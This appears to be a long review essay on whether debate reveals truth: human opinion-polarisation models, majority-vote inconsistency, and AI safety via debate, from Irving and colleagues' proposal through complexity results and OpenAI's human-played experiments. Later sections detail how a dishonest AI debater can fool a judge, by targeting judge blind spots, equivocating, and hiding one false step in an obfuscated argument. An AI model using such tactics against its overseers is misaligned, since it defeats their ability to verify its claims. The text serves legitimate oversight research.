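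Suppose Ann starts at 70% and Ben at 60%, and their trust stays fixed for simplicity. Both argue for the claim. Each treats the other's argument as a sign that the claim is false and multiplies the odds by 0.38/0.62, so Ann falls to 59% and Ben to 48%. Ann argues for the claim again, and Ben falls to 36%. He now argues against it, which sends Ann back up to 70%. From then on, every argument moves them further apart, although both initially favoured the claim.

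The two models differ on whether people can become immune to correction. In Gustafsson and Peterson's model, the moral fact keeps drawing everyone's opinions toward it, however wrong they are. In Laputa, a person who is confident of a falsehood loses trust in any source that contradicts her, including her own inquiries. Neither team fitted its model to data on how moral opinions change, so we can't tell from the simulations which is more realistic. But inferring the absence of moral facts from lasting disagreement requires an assumption about how people respond to contrary evidence.

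### Debates that are not ideal

No actual debate gives everyone an equal chance to speak and all the time they need. So if truth is defined as what ideal inquirers would agree on, the outcome of an actual debate doesn't establish what is true. The participants can only estimate what a better debate would have concluded. The ground truth in an experiment, such as an expert's verdict on a claim about COVID-19, would also be an estimate of what ideal inquirers would agree on.

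Treating agreement as evidence of truth is more useful than treating ideal agreement as the standard of truth, because it gives people a reason to ask how an agreement came about. As with Betz's debaters, it matters whether the participants started far apart and whether they copied each other. Agreement is also better evidence if the participants could object without penalty and accepted a test that could have proved them wrong. If twelve jurors agree because one of them bullied the rest, their agreement provides little more evidence than the bully's opinion alone.

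Someone who accepts only the procedural claim can still defend equal speaking time as fair, or as a way to bring out objections. But to find out whether the debate led to a sound decision, she needs a check that does not depend on agreement. *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making* (Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, 2017) proposes one for democratic decisions. A researcher reconstructs the arguments from the speeches or from the decision itself, then asks whether the reasons given support the conclusion. The researcher doesn't need to know which decision was right or wait to see the consequences. This check would expose the gamblers' mistake despite their agreement. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer acknowledge that it would miss the mistake of a group that reasons well from false premises.

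In AI debate, a debater that concedes loses, so the two debaters are not supposed to agree. The judge therefore has to reach a verdict without any evidence their agreement might have provided.

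## The view that a weak judge can settle a debate between strong AI systems

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that a person could judge a debate between two AI systems without knowing as much as they do, provided that each attacks the other's claims until the dispute comes down to something she can check. Similarly, a beginner at Go can count the score at the end of a game even if she can't tell whether a champion's move was good.

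Under their rules, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Her instructions might be to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. A win for one debater is a loss for the other. Developers train the system through self-play, in which it plays many games against a copy of itself and adjusts to win more often, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, users can take the opening answer without holding a debate.

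The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

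Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali before Alice mentioned the passport, and then sure of Alaska before Bob replied, but both times she would have been missing a relevant fact. The debate should therefore end when one debater has nothing left to say that could change her mind.

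### One path through a tree

A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices, the weather and every possible reply to every point. These possibilities form a tree that branches each time a debater chooses what to say. If each debater has ten possible statements at every turn and the debate lasts six turns, the judge hears one of a million possible debates.

One debate might be enough because the players can reason backwards from the last statement. Bob makes the sixth and final statement, so after five statements he has a won position if at least one of his ten options would convince the judge. Otherwise, Alice has a won position. Alice can work this out before she makes the fifth statement, so she looks for one that leaves Bob without a winning reply. Repeating this reasoning back to the first turn determines who has a won position at every point in the tree. Perfect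 players never turn a won position into a lost one, so the single debate that the judge hears has the same winner as the whole tree, and the judge only has to judge that debate correctly.

Debate works only if both debaters are strong. If Bob doesn't know about expedited passports, Alaska wins, and the judge has no way to tell that Bob missed a good reply.

Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave an argument unanswered, but in AI debate it is enough to refute one of the opponent's arguments. Otherwise the debaters would have to explore every branch of the tree. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still side with Bob.

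### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources a computer needs grow with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and let the debaters compute without limit.

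On her own, the judge can answer questions in the class P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one AI system shows her a solution, she can also settle questions in NP, where a yes answer has a proof that she can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be very hard to find a route through 200 cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. Other questions have no obvious short proof. For instance, a proof that the first player can force a win in a board game has to account for the opponent's replies as well as the opening move.

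A second debater can supply those replies. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) accepts | P |
| Alice | ∃x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, H accepts | PSPACE |

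PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. Nearly all specialists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Counting primes shows how a debate can replace an enormous computation. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Asked how many are below 8, she truthfully says four. Her claims now imply three primes from 8 to 15, where there are only two, so Bob challenges that half. She puts one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob challenges 12–15. She puts one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and he challenges 14–15. Finally, she says that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong, so Alice can choose which half contains the error but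 can't avoid having one. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, of which there are about 10³⁰, Bob needs 100 challenges, and the judge still tests only one number.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, that the judge makes no mistakes and follows a procedure suited to the problem, and that the question has a precise yes-or-no answer. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The idea of competing debaters is older than their paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work in theoretical computer science from 1981 and 1997.

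### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. Two players then saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could pick the ones that helped their case. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted better, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it.

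These gains aren't quite like for like, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate but only two with it. On the other hand, the liar could try all nine false digits and won the image if any of them worked. A closer comparison is a variant in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so debate still helped, but by 15 and 11.5 points instead of 29.5 and 37. Whether the liar had to commit to a digit in advance also made a large difference.

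When the liar did commit, most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't use the best refutation, which was to point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

The players chose each move using a search program that tried out 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, rather than learning to debate. The experiment is therefore evidence that near-optimal play favours honesty with this judge, but it did not test whether training would find such play. Irving and colleagues also played a version in which people argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal trial.

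### Making honesty affordable

In the prime-counting debate, an honest Bob has to know how many primes lie in enormous ranges. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so Bob may fail to find the error, in which case Alice's lie succeeds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires the honest side to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. It also aims for the judge to consult people as rarely as possible. Its example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody has time to read the whole document for every training example.

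They treat such a task as a computation in which some steps require a human opinion, which is also why they want two debaters. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge can question it. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this result fails when the computation depends on a "black box" such as human judgement, whereas the result for two debaters still holds.

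The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. Alice writes out every step of the computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If every step is right, he has no error to name. For a computation of T steps, the honest debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human opinions stays the same.

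Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. A lying debater has trouble keeping its story consistent because one copy doesn't know what another has said. Deleting the earlier messages from a language model's input is enough to create such a copy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to questions on which people disagree. Suppose one debater, Alice, is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out the badly flawed ones. She states the probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in a given study, say 75%. If her opponent, Bob, objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If he doesn't object, the two debaters together generate a random number that neither controls, and the computation continues as if one rater had answered. This stops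 Alice from choosing a series of answers that are each plausible but together very unlikely, a problem Irving and colleagues had no general way to solve.

Small errors in the probabilities can still add up. Suppose a conclusion requires all 100 opinions to be favourable. If each is certain to be favourable, the conclusion is certain, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect with a Lipschitz condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the opinions by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. In this example, an error of one percentage point becomes 63 points, so K is at least 63. If the computation instead picked one of the 100 opinions at random and followed it, K would be about 1. The number of opinions the judge needs grows with K²,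 so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The number of opinions the judge needs doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and a K of 1, the judge needs about 20 million opinions to settle one objection. These constants keep the proof simple, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer opinions, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

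The theorem also assumes that honest debaters can predict human opinions accurately, that those opinions are a sound basis for the answer, and that the question has an argument people could check in full if they had enough time. Much of PSPACE fails this last condition. When a question fails it, a liar may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest side cannot feasibly find. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues address that problem for claims that would still hold if the supporting evidence contained small errors.

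Chen and colleagues would prefer to do without the second debater, because debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this. They show that a judge can verify a single system's work by checking a sample of the human answers it relies on, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of those answers changed. This can't work for every computation, because if the result depends on every answer, the judge would have to check them all.

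### How much the judge has to read

Debate query complexity is the minimum number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated it for circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a checking circuit with a million gates. Alice says it is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to identify that gate, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge then reads three of Alice's bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. Alice loses if she has written that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 produces 1. The judge has read 23 bits out of more than a million.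 In general, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, so a circuit with a trillion gates would require at most 43 bits.

The judge can't do much better. If each bit she reads determines where she looks next, she can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places by reading ℓ bits. When the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, she therefore needs to read about 20.

The same method can reduce the judge's work. In the 2018 model, she may have to read a long debate and run a complicated procedure to decide who won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out that procedure too, and Bob points to one faulty step. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

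This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, along with an infallible judge and a circuit whose layout everyone knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds for debaters with limited computing power or for actual language models. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A person can check an AND gate in a second, but a single step in a legal argument may depend on whether a clause is ambiguous, which could take a lawyer an afternoon to decide.

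### Learning what the judge will accept

In the models discussed so far, the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from her verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this learning problem is the more important one. They doubt that even a very advanced AI will solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. They think its advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't.

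In each round of the model, a Proposer suggests an answer to a yes-or-no question, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know what kinds of judge they might face but not which one they have, and nobody tells them the true answer. The model counts the Proposer's wrong answers and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

In one example, the same question comes up every round, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The judge rules correctly after the strong one, whatever the Responder says, but after the weak one she rules for whichever answer the Responder's reply supports. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and the Responder's reply happens to support that answer, the Proposer wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake in every later round. A random start leads to this a quarter of the time, so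 on average the answer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

A Responder that was trying to win would have contradicted the Proposer. It has no incentive to do so here because Lechner and colleagues assume that each debater minimises its worst-case losses, and in the worst case the Responder loses every round whatever it says. When they count only the losses the Responder could have avoided, it does best to contradict the Proposer every time. The expected number of wrong answers is then at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. Developers therefore need to be careful about how they score the losing side.

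Even with better scoring, a debate can fail. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers try training debaters to cooperate. But this only helps if both debaters are trying to find the truth, and developers supervise them because they can't assume that. Irving and colleagues had already considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea because the two could agree on consistent lies.

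Wrong verdicts do more damage here than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, a number that Lechner and colleagues call the debate learning dimension. If k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow with k × d. For a learner who sees the true answers, apart from k wrong ones, mistakes can grow roughly with k alone once k is large. If d is 10 and k is 20, the debaters could make about 200 mistakes and the ordinary learner about 45, ignoring constant factors. So even a judge who is only occasionally wrong could lead the debaters to make many mistakes.

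### From optimal play to trained systems

A theorem about optimal play identifies the best strategy against a particular judge. To predict how trained systems will argue before people, we also need to know that people judge as the theorem assumes and that training finds that strategy.

Suppose the judge of the million-gate circuit rules correctly on 99.9% of the gates and misjudges the other 1,000. If Alice knows which ones those are, she can put her false step at one that affects the answer, and the judge will see nothing wrong when Bob points to it. A judge who is almost always right about a random gate can therefore be wrong in every debate. Stronger debaters make this worse because they are more likely to know where the judge errs. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for opinions that vary at random, but they leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong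 about certain questions.

As judges, people have at least one well-known weakness, belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Irving and colleagues expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people are above that threshold. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge.

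Even an unbiased judge has to be able to follow the debate. Two AI systems might dispute a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. They could narrow the dispute to one inference whose form she can check without knowing what its terms mean, but she might easily miss a subtle flaw in it. Other questions depend on many pieces of weak evidence. Alice can state an overall assessment and let Bob challenge one part of it, as in the prime-counting debate. This works when the overall assessment is the sum of its parts, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works otherwise.

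If debaters are trained only to win, one that is losing may gamble on a misleading argument, just as a losing Go player may start a risky fight. How hard the honest strategy is to learn also depends on the protocol. In some protocols, an honest debater can use one strategy against every opponent, while in others it needs a different reply to each dishonest strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when one strategy is enough.

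Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to refute and could forget how to refute them. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules this out, though the success of self-play in Go gave them some hope.

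## The view that exchanging arguments drives opinions apart

AI debate can fail because a debater lies or a judge makes mistakes. Sceptics about debate in general argue that it can fail even when everyone is sincere, holds consistent beliefs and responds to every argument, because people with different beliefs can respond to the same argument in different ways and end up further apart. People also tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion, but the strongest sceptical case doesn't depend on this bias.

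This view concerns issue polarisation, in which people form groups and opinions grow more alike within each group but further apart between groups. It differs from affective polarisation, in which the groups come to dislike each other. The political scientist Lilliana Mason found that Americans had polarised more in their feelings about each other than in their opinions.

### Like-minded company and selective memory

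In *Differentiation without Distancing* (2013), the sociologists Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache simulated how exchanging arguments can polarise a group. Each simulated person remembers six arguments for or against a proposal, and the balance between them determines her opinion. She is more likely to talk to people whose opinions resemble hers. When she picks up an argument from one of them, she forgets the one she has held longest. Two people who mildly favour a new road probably have different reasons, so after they talk, both have more reasons to favour it. Opponents of the road strengthen each other's opposition in the same way, and the population can split into two extreme camps.

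*Rational Social and Political Polarization* (Singer et al., 2019) simulates a group in which everyone hears everyone else. Each person can remember only seven of the 500 reasons that bear on a question. When they receive a new reason, they drop whichever one least supports their current opinion.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each remember three reasons about a defendant's guilt. Ann's have weights of +3, +2 and −2, so she leans towards guilty with a total of +3. Ben's are −3, −2 and +2, for a total of −3. They both hear a new reason with a weight of +1 and then one with a weight of −1, which cancel out. Ann drops her −2 to make room for the +1 and then discards the −1, so her total rises to +6. Ben drops his +2 and then the +1, and his total falls to −6. If they had pooled all their reasons and forgotten none, both totals would have been 0.

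Singer and colleagues consider this way of forgetting rational for people who can't remember everything. But the limit of seven comes from research on short-term memory, such as holding a phone number in mind for half a minute, and jurors can take notes. The effect disappears when memory is perfect. The effect in Mäs and Flache's model also depends on a condition, that people prefer like-minded company. One might therefore hope that taking notes would prevent the first problem and mixing people with different views would prevent the second.

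*Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) presents a model in which ideally rational people form factions because their background beliefs affect how they interpret new evidence. For example, suppose a company publishes a reassuring study of its product. People who trust the company will take the study as evidence that the product is safe, while people who think the company publishes such studies only when it has something to hide will take it as evidence of danger.

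### Sincere debaters with perfect memory

In *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, Kopecky (2022) tested whether argument alone can polarise people. He used Betz's model, in which debaters revise a position only when an accepted argument rules it out. Fifty simulated debaters started with random positions on 20 sentences, and all of them heard and remembered every argument. At each step, a randomly chosen debater addressed an argument with two or three premises to another debater. In each debate, either everyone used the same one of Betz's four strategies, or debaters picked one at random each time they argued. Kopecky ran 1,000 debates for each of these options and stopped them at a density of about 0.8, when roughly 16 of the million or so possible positions remained.

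Software then sorted the debaters into groups with similar positions. Group divergence measures how much more debaters disagree with outsiders than with members of their own group. If they disagree with fellow members on 2 of the 20 sentences and with outsiders on 10, the divergence is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

| Strategy | Whose premises | Average divergence | Least polarised tenth of debates | Most polarised tenth |
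|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Speaker's | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Fortify | Speaker's | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Random mix | Either | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Undercut | Opponent's | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Convert | Opponent's | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Average divergence rose under every strategy, and so did agreement within the groups. Debaters who argued from their opponents' premises were much more likely to avoid polarisation. Divergence stayed below 0.2 in 16% of the convert debates but in only 0.8% of the attack debates. But the most polarised tenth of debates looked similar under every strategy. Few debates ended with two sharply opposed camps. Kopecky warns against applying the results directly to people.

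The strategies probably have different effects because their arguments can influence different people. A debater who argues from her own beliefs can influence only people who share her premises. Some of them accept her conclusion and move closer to her position. Others give up a premise and move further from it, and her later arguments from that premise no longer affect them.

Kopecky also started some debates with two camps of 25 who disagreed about every sentence. Divergence fell quickly to a medium level when they argued from their opponents' premises, but stayed at its maximum throughout when they argued from their own. In the second case, no argument ever forces anyone to change their mind, because everyone in the other camp rejects the premises and everyone in the speaker's own camp already accepts the conclusion. Two shared beliefs would be enough to change this, because a debater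 could argue from them to a conclusion that the other camp rejects.

In Kopecky's 2025 dissertation, debaters could also suspend judgement. Three opposed groups found some common ground when new sentences came up on which nobody had a settled view. Without new sentences, groups that only fortified their own beliefs stayed almost completely divided for a long time. Fortifying even divided groups that had initially agreed on 80% of the sentences. Scientists do much the same when they collect support for a theory, so a habit that is good for each person's reasoning can still divide a group.

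### When language models write the arguments

These simulated debaters exchange logical formulas. In *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, Betz (2021) used debaters that exchange English sentences instead. Twenty copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, discussed whether drugs should be legal. Each copy's memory could hold eight short posts, which at first came from an online debating site. To measure a copy's opinion, Betz checked whether the posts in its memory made the model more likely to continue with a claim for legalisation or against it. He ran 150 conversations for each combination of settings.

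In some conversations the copies only passed existing posts around. When they chose posts at random, they formed neither two camps nor a consensus. When they preferred posts from copies with similar opinions, as in Mäs and Flache's model, each of these outcomes became fairly common. When they preferred posts that confirmed their own opinions, as in Singer and colleagues' model, they rarely formed either.

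The results changed when the copies also wrote posts. The predictability of their writing, which Betz controlled with two settings, then mattered most. Copies that kept to likely wording reached full consensus in more than 70% of conversations, whereas copies with more freedom did so in fewer than 2%. How they chose what to read made much less difference. In one conversation, a copy that favoured legalisation wrote a post predicting that legalisation would lead to violent crime, then picked up two posts against it from others. The copy's support fell from 0.64 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

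The frequent consensus is not evidence that the copies found the truth, because they all ran on the same model and Betz's prompts included a statement that the speaker more or less agreed with its peers. He also tested only one topic, with a model far weaker than current ones. The experiment is more useful as a criticism of the earlier simulations, which assume a fixed stock of reasons although people in a real debate can invent new ones.

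### Majorities that contradict themselves

A group that still disagrees after a debate may decide to vote. Suppose three engineers are advising a town below a dam. They all agree that the town must evacuate if the dam is damaged and heavy rain is coming, but they disagree about the facts.

| | The dam is damaged | Heavy rain is coming | The town must evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | Yes | No | No |
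| Engineer 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. If the town follows the majority on the premises, it evacuates against the advice of two of the three engineers. If it follows the majority on evacuation, it does not evacuate, even though most of the engineers think the dam is damaged and most expect heavy rain.

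Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, simulated how often majority voting produces an inconsistent position. They generated more than 20,000 groups of 51 experts. Each expert held a consistent position on 20 sentences, and each group voted on every sentence. They measured diversity by the chance that two members picked at random hold different types of position. The majority's position was consistent in 95% of the least diverse groups but only 29% of the most diverse.

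The majority was consistent in 79% of the most polarised groups, compared with about 30% of the moderately polarised ones. When a group splits into two tight camps, the larger camp wins every vote, and its position is consistent. More argument did not reliably help diverse groups. At a density of 0.8, most of the highly diverse groups still contradicted themselves.

An inconsistent majority must be wrong about something, but it can still be more accurate than its members are on average. If any one of the three engineers is right about everything, the majority is right about two of the three questions, while the engineers average 1.67. But the town can't tell which of the majority's answers is wrong. In AI debate, a panel's majority answers could also contradict each other if the judges voted separately on each step of an argument. Judges who vote only on the winner avoid the contradiction,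 but they may not agree on any reason for their verdict.

### Polarisation is not error

Kopecky's simulations don't specify which sentences are true, so they can't show that polarised debaters are less accurate. One group may be moving towards the truth while the other stays where it is. In the next example, p, q and r are all true, and Ann and Ben both start out accepting only p.

| Argument accepted | Ann's beliefs about p, q, r | Ben's beliefs about p, q, r | Disagreements | Right beliefs (Ann, Ben) |
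|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | true, false, false | true, false, false | 0 | 1, 1 |
| p, therefore q | true, true, false | false, false, false | 2 | 2, 0 |
| q, therefore r | true, true, true | false, false, false | 3 | 3, 0 |
| Not p, therefore r | true, true, true | false, false, true | 2 | 3, 1 |
| Not p, therefore q | true, true, true | false, true, true | 1 | 3, 2 |
| q, therefore p | true, true, true | true, true, true | 0 | 3, 3 |

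After two good arguments, Ann and Ben go from complete agreement to complete disagreement. Yet their average number of correct beliefs rises from 1 to 1.5, because Ann has reached the truth. The remaining arguments persuade Ben because each starts from something he believes.

Kopecky also thinks that issue polarisation need not be harmful if people keep talking. He points out that geologists in the early twentieth century were polarised but came to agree when they had better data. But anyone who listened to Ann and Ben only until the second argument would find two people with consistent and opposite beliefs, and could not tell from this which was right.

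### How little a short debate rules out

Optimists can reply that enough argument eventually leaves no room for disagreement. In his dissertation, Kopecky continued a sample of debates until only one position was left. Debaters who used the convert strategy had mostly converged shortly before then. Those who fortified their own beliefs often stayed divided until no other position was left. Two camps that disagree about everything would never narrow the options to one position by arguing only from their own beliefs, because none of their arguments rules out either camp's position.

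Real debates are also much shorter than simulated ones. Kopecky's 2022 simulated debates took between 91 and 131 arguments on average, depending on the strategy, to reach a density of 0.8, and many were still polarised at that point. An argument with two premises rules out at most one in eight of the original positions. Six such arguments about 20 sentences therefore leave at least 262,144 of the 1,048,576 positions, so the density is no more than 0.1.

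The sceptical case is strongest against debates that stop this early. Whether the participants' opinions have converged or diverged by then depends heavily on their initial opinions and whose premises they used, so it is poor evidence of who is right. The judge in AI debate may also start with her own beliefs, and an argument gives her no reason to change her mind if she rejects one of its premises.

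## Whether a false step can be hidden in a long argument

Optimists about AI debate expect an honest debater to expose any false step in a dishonest opponent's argument. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can do this only because he knows how many primes lie in each range. Without that knowledge, he would have to guess which half to challenge. Debaters ran into this problem in practice when people tested AI debate with humans in the AIs' place.

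### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested AI debate in the second half of 2019 with people in the roles of the AI systems. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. In a typical puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

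Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections were still open. The team therefore made both sides break their arguments into a few short claims. Each round took up one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge ruled only on the last and narrowest claim.

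Dishonest debaters could still exploit vague wording. One argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but their displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

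The team addressed this with cross-examination. The honest debater asks earlier copies of the opponent what "the iceberg" meant. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent is committed to one meaning, which makes one of the steps false. If they don't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one version of the rules instead used a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

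Cross-examination works against a debater who is evasive about her own argument. Barnes found a different problem when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts further. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

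### One false step in a thousand

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often deliberately make a long argument in which neither debater knows where the error is, even though both know the conclusion is false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If Bob knows which one, he can name it and win, but if he has to guess, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Cross-examining copies of Alice doesn't help him, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either, and her copies can answer every question consistently without revealing it.

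Each of the 1,000 steps, taken separately, looks 99.9% likely to be true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In Alice's argument that chance is zero, because exactly one step is false, yet each step is still 99.9% likely to be true. Being confident in each step therefore doesn't justify confidence in the conclusion.

The judge learns very little from checking a sample of steps. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a 1,000-step argument is sound and that it has one false step. She checks 100 steps at random and finds them all true. She would always get this result with a sound argument, but she would also get it 90% of the time with a flawed one, so her confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 53%.

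Barnes and Christiano describe a way to hide a false step in a long argument. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge will hold. She picks a relevant fact that neither debater knows, such as whether a batch of steel meets the standard. She then claims that the steel meets the standard and that, if it does, the bridge will hold. If the steel meets the standard, the second claim is false. If it doesn't, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition fails. Her opponent, Bob, may know from long experience that bridges of this design collapse, but he can't tell which claim to attack unless he knows about the steel. Alice can keep splitting claims in a similar way, so that each true claim gives two true ones and the false claim gives one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

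Finding the false claim can be practically impossible. Fast tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors other than 1 and itself, but they don't reveal them. Alice claims that it has none. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Each time Bob challenges a range, she splits it in the same way. If Bob could always tell which range to challenge, about 1,000 challenges would lead him to a factor, but the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

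That example might not fool a judge. Bob could explain that it is much easier to test whether a number has factors than to find them, so Alice's failure to find one proves little. But the OpenAI team could write obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no similar giveaway in them. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how often a determined opponent could expose them.

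Judges also cannot distrust all long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. The team wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater. Experts often know an answer because they have seen many similar problems, but a layperson can check it only through a much longer argument. If judges rejected long arguments whenever a critic insisted there must be a mistake somewhere, dishonest critics could defeat honest arguments.

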